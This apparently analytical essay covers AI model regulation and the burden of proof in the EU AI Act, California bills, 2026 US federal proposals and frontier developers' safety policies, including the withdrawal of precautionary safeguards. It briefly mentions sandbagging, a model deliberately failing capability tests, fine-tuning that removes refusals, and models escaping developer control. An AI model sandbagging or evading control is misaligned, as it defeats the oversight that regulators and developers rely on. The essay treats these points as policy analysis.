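Drugs also stay the same after testing, whereas an AI model may gain new abilities from better tools, and its developer may update it every few months. Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, objects that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date in six months. He expects a licensing system to favour large companies and would rather make developers buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. His point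 about timing is strong. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's final review alone at 6 to 10 months, so a model could be out of date before a review of that length ended. Insurance, however, would not cover the worst harms, because no developer or insurer could pay for a pandemic.

Aircraft certification may be a better guide for products that change, and *Certified Safe* bases most of its proposed scheme on it. The regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements during training, and the developer plans an experiment for each one. The regulator then checks the results and specifies how the developer may release the model. The scheme would cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so the regulator would have few to examine, unlike the EPA with its 62,000 chemicals. But *Certified Safe* lists choosing the requirements and designing reliable experiments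 among the main unsolved problems, so making developers responsible for providing evidence would not by itself make good evidence available.

*Certified Safe* supports its choice with the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024. This count is also selective. It leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in an aircraft that the American regulator had certified after delegating much of the work to Boeing. It also ends before January 2025, when a collision over Washington killed 67 people, although the aircraft's certification did not cause that crash. Aviation is still very safe, but the 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator relying too heavily on a company's judgment of its own product.

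The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes requiring approval for a different reason. It expects that officials who could refuse a model would use that power to punish companies they disliked, and considers the danger especially great for a product that can create speech. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), did not give officials that power. It states that its section on voluntary reviews doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It also tells officials to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold on it. An article on the legal site Just Security describes this as the scaffolding for a mandatory system, and calls the government's unwillingness to make it binding regrettable.

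Judges can limit the political abuse that Cato fears if the law requires a regulator to give reasons and lets companies appeal. In the asbestos case, companies used this kind of review to expose flaws in the EPA's calculations. A classified benchmark would make such an appeal harder, because a company can't easily challenge a test it isn't allowed to see.

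## When do AI laws and company policies presume that a model is dangerous?

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 calculations could cause large-scale harm, unless its provider shows otherwise. California considered a similar rule in 2024 but dropped it. American laws since then have mostly required developers to publish information. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would require the government to prove its case to a judge before blocking a model.

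### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These include evaluating the models, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft and tampering (European Commission, 2025). Providers of a model presumed to pose systemic risk must meet these duties but may still sell it.

Article 51 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Testing every model for them would be slow, so the Act presumes them in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

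A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens, just above the threshold, and 0.96 × 10^25 to train on 16 trillion, just below it. The two models would probably have nearly the same abilities, which is a good reason to let providers contest the presumption.

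The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class. The provider therefore has to supply the evidence, and inconclusive evidence counts against it.

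Below 10^25 operations, the burden is on the Commission. It can still designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but it has to justify the decision using criteria in an annex to the Act. (The provider can later ask for a reassessment.)

Timing makes the presumption hard to rebut. The provider has to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it, as stated in a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The notification may then fall due while the model is incomplete, when the provider can only forecast its capabilities. A company training the most capable model yet also can't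 point to stronger models already in use, as a company far behind the leaders could.

A provider also should not be able to rebut the presumption of danger just by showing that rivals have overtaken its model, because a model that could help a novice grow a virus keeps that ability when a better model appears. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models at any given time or from others with an equivalent impact, and the second part gives officials grounds to reject the provider's argument.

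The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the arguments it accepts or rejects. The list alone can't show outsiders how strong the evidence has to be, or help the next provider prepare a better case.

### Models similar to ones already judged safe

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to comply with these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. Inconclusive evidence should therefore count against release, although the company makes the first judgment.

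Under the code, a company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The company has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and that the company knows of no difference between the models that would foreseeably raise the risk. This is a second rebuttable presumption, in the developer's favour. It saves effort on small or specialised versions of a model, but it relies on the first assessment being right. If poor elicitation missed a dangerous ability in the reference model, the same quick benchmarks could miss it in the new one.

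### California's exemption and why it disappeared

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at first included something close to the EU's presumption. The April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models that developers could expect to perform about as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties through a "limited duty exemption" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

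The bill required the developer to allow for a safety margin and for changes that people might make to the model after training. An ability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to elicit it. However, the bill also included a test of marginal risk, under which an ability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

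A developer could claim the exemption in two ways. Before training, it could compare its planned model with a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or with another exempt model. The planned model had to perform worse than the comparison model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. After training, the developer could rely on capability tests it had described in its safety protocol.

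The developer certified the claim under penalty of perjury and stated its reasons, but nobody had to approve it. If the developer made an honest mistake before training, it could stay within the law by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the other requirements. But it could not rely on an exemption that ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if, for example, a developer of a comparable model had already identified it. This rule was sensible because it would have stopped a developer from relying on a test that others had shown to be poor. In a lawsuit, though, the state would ordinarily have had to prove that the developer had broken the law.

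In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), gave two reasons. The first was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer couldn't test a model without training it, and supposedly couldn't train it without first deciding that it was exempt.

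The April text doesn't support the second half of that complaint, because it said that a developer "may" make the determination, replacing an earlier "shall". A developer without an exemption could still train its model if it had security measures, a way to shut the model down and a safety protocol, and it could claim the exemption afterwards. The real but narrower difficulty was that only developers of fairly weak models could have claimed the exemption in advance.

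The committee's other reason was that the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Without the exemption, developers could no longer rebut the presumption of risk. Yet the committee acknowledged in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". It wanted a state agency to be able to change the threshold starting in 2027. That would help if a whole class of models proved harmless, but not if a single large model turned out to be weak.

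*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that removing the exemption raised costs without improving safety. This objection is fair for companies well behind the leaders, which could have honestly compared their models with a weaker one at little expense. The change had a clearer benefit for companies near the front, because they could no longer exempt themselves from the duties by their own judgment.

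The standard of proof also became looser. Before the exemption disappeared, legislators had already replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", as a later version from the California Legislature shows. In August they changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Reasonable care is the usual standard in lawsuits over accidents. It requires a developer to show that it acted carefully rather than that its model lacks a hazardous capability, so a careful company could release a dangerous model and still meet the standard.

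### State laws based on disclosure

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new frontier models, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The bill New York's legislators first passed also prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the law close to California's.

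Both laws place a burden of production on developers. Neither requires a developer to convince an official that a model is safe before releasing it, so a developer that makes the required disclosures can release a model in the middle zone. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have ruled out a capability without good evidence could face a penalty.

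According to thezvi, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law called for a framework similar to Illinois's SB 315 that would override state laws on the same risks. The plan would have required developers to submit to testing, but OpenAI opposed letting the government's testing centre approve or block models, so developers would not have had to persuade the testers that their models were safe.

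### What the federal government asks for

President Trump's order of June 2026 lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to a model, so no developer formally has to prove anything. In practice, companies may feel obliged to satisfy the reviewers, but outsiders can't see what would satisfy them. CBS News reported that companies don't have to disclose whether they have taken part.

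The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a review without published thresholds or deadlines gives officials discretion rather than a process they must follow. She points out that while officials were developing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. The government can evidently restrict a model by other means, so the lack of a formal burden of proof doesn't guarantee that a developer is free to release it.

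The White House also reached a voluntary accord with six technology companies in December 2026. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will therefore have to produce evidence for auditors they choose and pay.

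Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would put the burden of persuasion on the government. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and their models and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend a model.

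The judge could block a model only after finding a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws and that its text was an early, private draft.

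TechSpot joked that the bill would tolerate $999 million of damage and 49 deaths. The same complaint could be made about any threshold. A more important problem is that "foreseeable" doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. Suppose the judge required the government to show that a model was more likely than not to have a dangerous capability. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as restricting a harmless model, the decision rule described earlier would restrict any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the judge would be requiring a probability about 50 times as high.

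The draft also differs sharply from Anthropic's own policy in 2025, under which the company gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule the danger out. To block that model under the draft, the government would have had to establish a danger that Anthropic's own testers had not. The difference may be justified, because blocking a model is a more drastic step than adding safeguards, and a judge can prevent officials from punishing companies they dislike. But the court process would be of little use against a model whose danger has been neither established nor ruled out.

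By 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing stricter rules for developers. According to Common Dreams, his outline included risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. It also included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would apply even if nobody had evidence of danger.

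*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, proposes that government agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories, set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies would have full access to models and test whether the safeguards matched the risk. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

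This plan would reduce companies' power to judge their own evidence. But it doesn't settle which level applies when tests are inconclusive, or whether an unsure examiner could stop a release. The nuclear and biological hazard scales it is modeled on work best when people know what material they are handling, but the classification of an AI model is often in dispute.

None of these proposals had become federal law by December 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities in Congress to press for rules on frontier models, but thought divided government made their scope and timing uncertain.

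| Measure | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act, above 10^25 operations | Provider: that the model presents no systemic risk | Extra duties apply |
| EU Act, at or below 10^25 | Commission: that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent | No extra duties |
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Developer: that it can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | No exemption |
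| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer: its safety framework and risk assessments | Release allowed |
| June 2026 order | Nobody, formally | Release allowed under the order |
| Anthropic's October 2026 draft | Commerce Department: a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe | Release allowed |
| November 2026 framework | Examiners test whether safeguards match the hazard level | Not specified |

### "Unless", "reach" and "attain" in company policies

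METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from 12 companies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. But two companies with the same threshold can treat an uncertain case differently, depending on how they word the rule.

Anthropic's 2025 policy combined two presumptions. One let a model keep the existing safeguards if it was not notably more capable than the last fully assessed model. The other required stronger safeguards after a full assessment unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. A developer using this system has to set the trigger for a full assessment low enough to catch models that might be dangerous, because the second presumption applies only to models that get one.

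OpenAI worded its rule differently. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the company's policy, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for systems that "reach High capability", and also during development for those that reach Critical. Read literally, this applies to models that have crossed a threshold, and it leaves open what should happen if nobody knows whether a model has. OpenAI chose caution when it was unsure about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, but the summary would not clearly have prevented it from doing the opposite.

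OpenAI also sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025, biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Nuclear and radiological risks and sandbagging did not yet meet them, so OpenAI put them in a research category. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes the policy practical, but a danger that nobody can measure yet doesn't trigger the safeguards. The burden of proof for such dangers is in effect on whoever wants to add them to the list.

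The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise committed the company to detect "the attainment of such capability levels" and to prepare plans for when models attained them. The later alert threshold partly covers uncertain cases, because it requires the company to act before it knows that a model has reached a critical level. Google DeepMind applied extra safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on this basis, while it was still uncertain whether the model had reached such a level.

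A policy's exact wording matters most when caution becomes burdensome. A company whose practice is stricter than its policy can relax the practice without breaking a promise. But if the policy requires safeguards "unless" the company has shown that a model is below the threshold, the company can't drop them without showing this unless it breaks the policy or openly changes it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, adopted a policy in December 2026 that makes some public downloads conditional on a documented margin of safety. This puts the burden of proof on the developer for the one kind of release that nobody can undo. The policy is also stricter than requiring a model to be below a threshold today, because a model that only just passes has no margin. The protection it gives will depend on how large a margin the company requires and whether outsiders can check it.

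### Why lawmakers use compute, and what it misses

Legislators have relied on training compute largely because it is easy to check. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training begins, and can't lower the figure by choosing an easy test or having the model fail on purpose. A capability test measures danger more directly, but a regulator can't run one before the model exists.

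Compute is a weak test of danger because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10^24 operations could match one that had needed 10^25, while falling well below the EU's threshold. California's April 2024 bill guarded against this by also covering models expected to match the performance of a large 2024 model. By June, the bill had dropped that test and added a requirement that a model's training compute cost more than $100 million. If computing prices halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and no longer be covered, even though it was just as capable.

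Compute thresholds are especially poor at catching changes made after training. The California committee compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after further training on about 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times fewer. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a new dangerous ability, but further training can remove a model's refusals, and such training would use far too little compute to cross the bill's separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

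The EU Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The recitals, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also call for benchmarks to supplement the threshold. There are reasons to move the threshold both up and down, which will make updating it harder. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it should rise as the leading models grow, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it if the aim is to pick out models with a particular dangerous ability.

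These weaknesses matter less if crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to test its model and report the results, because an unnecessary test burdens a developer far less than an unnecessary ban. But compute would be a poor basis for blocking a release. De Mooy suggests a similar division for the American reviews. The government would publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face a review, but keep the tests classified. Export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on encryption key length, for example.

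## Can a precautionary designation be withdrawn?

In May 2025 Anthropic planned to keep testing Claude Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It had not reached a conclusion by the following February, when its *Risk Report* (2026) described "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and Anthropic's more advanced models. By then the company was applying the same protections to every model with similar or greater general capabilities.

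### How Opus 4 became the yardstick

Anthropic gathered little new evidence when it tested the next model, Opus 4.1, in August 2025. It concentrated on ruling out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, and it ran no trial with people and held no sessions with outside experts. It then kept the model at ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" and referred readers to its original explanation. That was reasonable for a small update, but the tests could not show whether Opus 4 had needed the ASL-3 protections. Once a developer has applied the safeguards for one threshold, it has more reason to test for the next, because the result could still change what it does.

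The February report relied on the same trial. Anthropic had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6, so it reported the 2.53-times uplift it had measured for Opus 4. The automated scores had risen since Opus 4. On the second long-form virology task, Opus 4 had scored 0.72, in the middle zone, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, above the rule-in line of 0.8. The higher scores make Opus 4.6 look more dangerous, but they are not evidence about Opus 4.

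Anthropic said it was uncertain because it didn't know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, and testers had to use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. A larger version of the same trial would give a more precise estimate of uplift on a written plan, but it wouldn't resolve any of these problems.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 replaced the CBRN-3 threshold with one for known chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1. The wording is nearly the same but omits radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that access to materials is a bigger obstacle to building those weapons than knowledge is.

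The new policy replaced the question about Opus 4 and left it unanswered. At CB-1, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing a model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument depends on the safeguards as well as the model, so a developer can make it without knowing whether the model is above the threshold. *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, likewise describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out.

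The evidence about newer models has become stronger. Another page of that summary, *CB Threat Models*, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" by Mythos Preview, although this may not be Anthropic's own wording. Anthropic has also reported significant uplift from Fable 5. Neither statement confirms that Opus 4 was above the threshold in 2025.

Version 3 also made it harder to relax the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic had said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4. It now promised to keep protections at least as robust for models that reach the known-weapons threshold. It could still clear an individual model by showing that the model falls below that threshold.

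Anthropic's promise to pause became weaker in version 3 of its policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3 promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

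Anthropic has therefore made no promise to wait if the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Inconclusive evidence about competitors counts in favour of continuing under these parts of version 3, whereas the 2025 policy treated inconclusive evidence about a model as a reason for caution.

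Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy partly because its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, and its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The company also thought it might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the strictest of its own security standards for model weights was "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

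These difficulties are real, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may rewrite when it becomes hard to keep, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and decided against defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. In April, after comments from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that freedom doesn't replace a commitment to pause.

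### Lighter safeguards without a downgrade

No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a precautionary designation because it concluded that the model was below the threshold. A company could relax its safeguards without announcing it, so the public record may be incomplete.

The closest cases to a withdrawal involve new, smaller models. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2, although the larger Sonnet 4.5 had ASL-3 protections. Haiku's best score in five attempts at the first virology task was 0.76, in the middle zone and just short of the rule-in line. In August 2025, less than three weeks after treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. It had concluded that the model stayed below High even when OpenAI's own researchers trained it for dangerous tasks. A developer can therefore clear a model after designating a stronger one, but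 neither decision was a downgrade, because the cleared models had never carried the designation.

Developers have also relaxed safeguards while keeping the designation. By February 2026 Anthropic had scaled back its monitoring of completed exchanges, part of the original ASL-3 package, because it had not found the results useful enough. It had also exempted some vetted customers from the classifiers, including a life sciences company that could use up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier by rewriting the rules it follows and retraining it. These changes make a mistaken designation less burdensome, but they don't establish whether the model has the dangerous capability.

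Safeguards can also be missing for other reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, as the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. A designation therefore doesn't guarantee that every safeguard is working for every user.

### What could justify a downgrade

A developer could produce better evidence about the same model. This is harder than clearing a new model if earlier tests raised suspicion. The earlier examples assumed that a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless restriction. On that assumption, a developer that starts from a 10% chance of danger needs a result about 11 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If earlier tests have raised the chance to 30%, the result has to be about 43 times as likely. The developer would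 also have to repeat the elicitation with the latest tools.

A developer could also change the threshold. Anthropic did so in October 2024, when it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently, at the level the company had first considered, would not require ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic, reaching that level would instead lead to more testing. The company had chosen that level partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

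In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The July version covers models that could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which seems harder to reach than significant help. But it also broadens the threshold by counting weapons about as damaging as COVID-19. When a developer changes a threshold, it should publish its verdict on existing models under both versions, so that readers can see whether a model fell below the threshold because of new evidence or because the threshold changed.

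Judging models against the new threshold is no easier. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of Anthropic's case for placing that model below CB-2 depends on the model's failures in sessions with experts and non-experts, including poor strategic judgment and badly calibrated technical advice. A developer can't easily repeat such sessions for every old model it might want to reclassify.

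Finally, the model might come to add less risk because rivals offer equally useful models or governments improve their defences. If the baseline is fixed, such as Anthropic's 2023 tools, rivals catching up would not lower the model's measured uplift. A developer could still argue that restricting the model no longer prevents much harm. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic now requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive.

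### Why reversals are rare

New models usually come out before studies of the old ones are finished. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Three stronger Opus models followed Opus 4 within nine months, so a study that cleared Opus 4 in 2026 would have had little effect on what most customers could use.

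The developer also has little financial reason to pay for the trial. Suppose an old model will cost $20 million to run over its remaining life, including classifiers that add 23.7% to the computing cost. Removing them would save about $3.8 million. If the trial cost $5 million and had a 50% chance of clearing the model, the expected saving would be only $1.9 million. Biologists would benefit from fewer refusals, but they can't run the trial without access to a version of the model without safeguards.

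A mistaken downgrade would probably also attract more blame than keeping needless safeguards. If someone used the model in an attack, investigators could identify who had removed its safeguards and when. Needless safeguards affect many users, but each loses only a little. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, since the public can see the victims of a bad drug more easily than the patients who waited for a good one.

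### Two formal routes

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model the European Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can request a reassessment once six months have passed. The provider must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission has to consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

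This procedure leaves the burden on the provider, because the designation stands unless the Commission changes it. The requirement for new reasons prevents the provider from repeating an argument it has already lost. But the wording applies the procedure to models that the Commission has designated by decision, and doesn't mention models that are in the class only because of the compute presumption. Six months is also a long wait for a model that may soon have a successor.

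The FDA has removed a precaution it placed on clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia in patients whom other drugs haven't helped. Clozapine can cause a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, so the FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests. Under a later safety programme, doctors had to report the results before pharmacies could dispense the drug. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that this reporting was unnecessary for safe use. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part in the programme, and it formally ended the programme that June.

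The FDA decided that the clozapine programme was no longer needed to keep the drug's benefits above its risks, and expected patients to get the drug more easily without it. It kept the warning about blood cells and still recommended the tests, so it did not treat clozapine as harmless. The decision therefore resembles Anthropic's move to a narrower classifier more than a finding that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

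The FDA had advantages that AI developers lack. Clozapine had stayed the same for 35 years, and doctors could count the patients who developed the side effect. Psychiatrists and families also had a strong reason to press for the change, because the drug would still be in use afterwards. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, and nobody can count the attacks its safeguards prevented.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

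One way to stop precautions from lasting indefinitely is to give them an expiry date. Whoever wanted to keep the safeguards would then have to justify them again. This would be risky for models that might help someone make biological weapons, because a model could lose its safeguards if no study finished in time. A developer could benefit from delaying the study.

A scheduled review is safer because the safeguards stay in place unless someone produces evidence for removing them. The right interval between reviews depends on how long the tests take. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, while a laboratory trial with novices can take most of a year. Anthropic could combine these reviews with the risk report its policy requires on all its public models every three to six months. Each report could list the models that still have a precautionary designation, what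 evidence would clear them and whether anyone is collecting it.

These reviews would be more useful if they focused on the models that developers compare new models against. A convincing study of Opus 4 would come too late to help most of that model's users. But if it showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic would have a reason to release future small models of similar or lower ability with ordinary safeguards. The study would then be worth more than the few million dollars saved on the old model, so a developer or public funder would have a better reason to pay for it.
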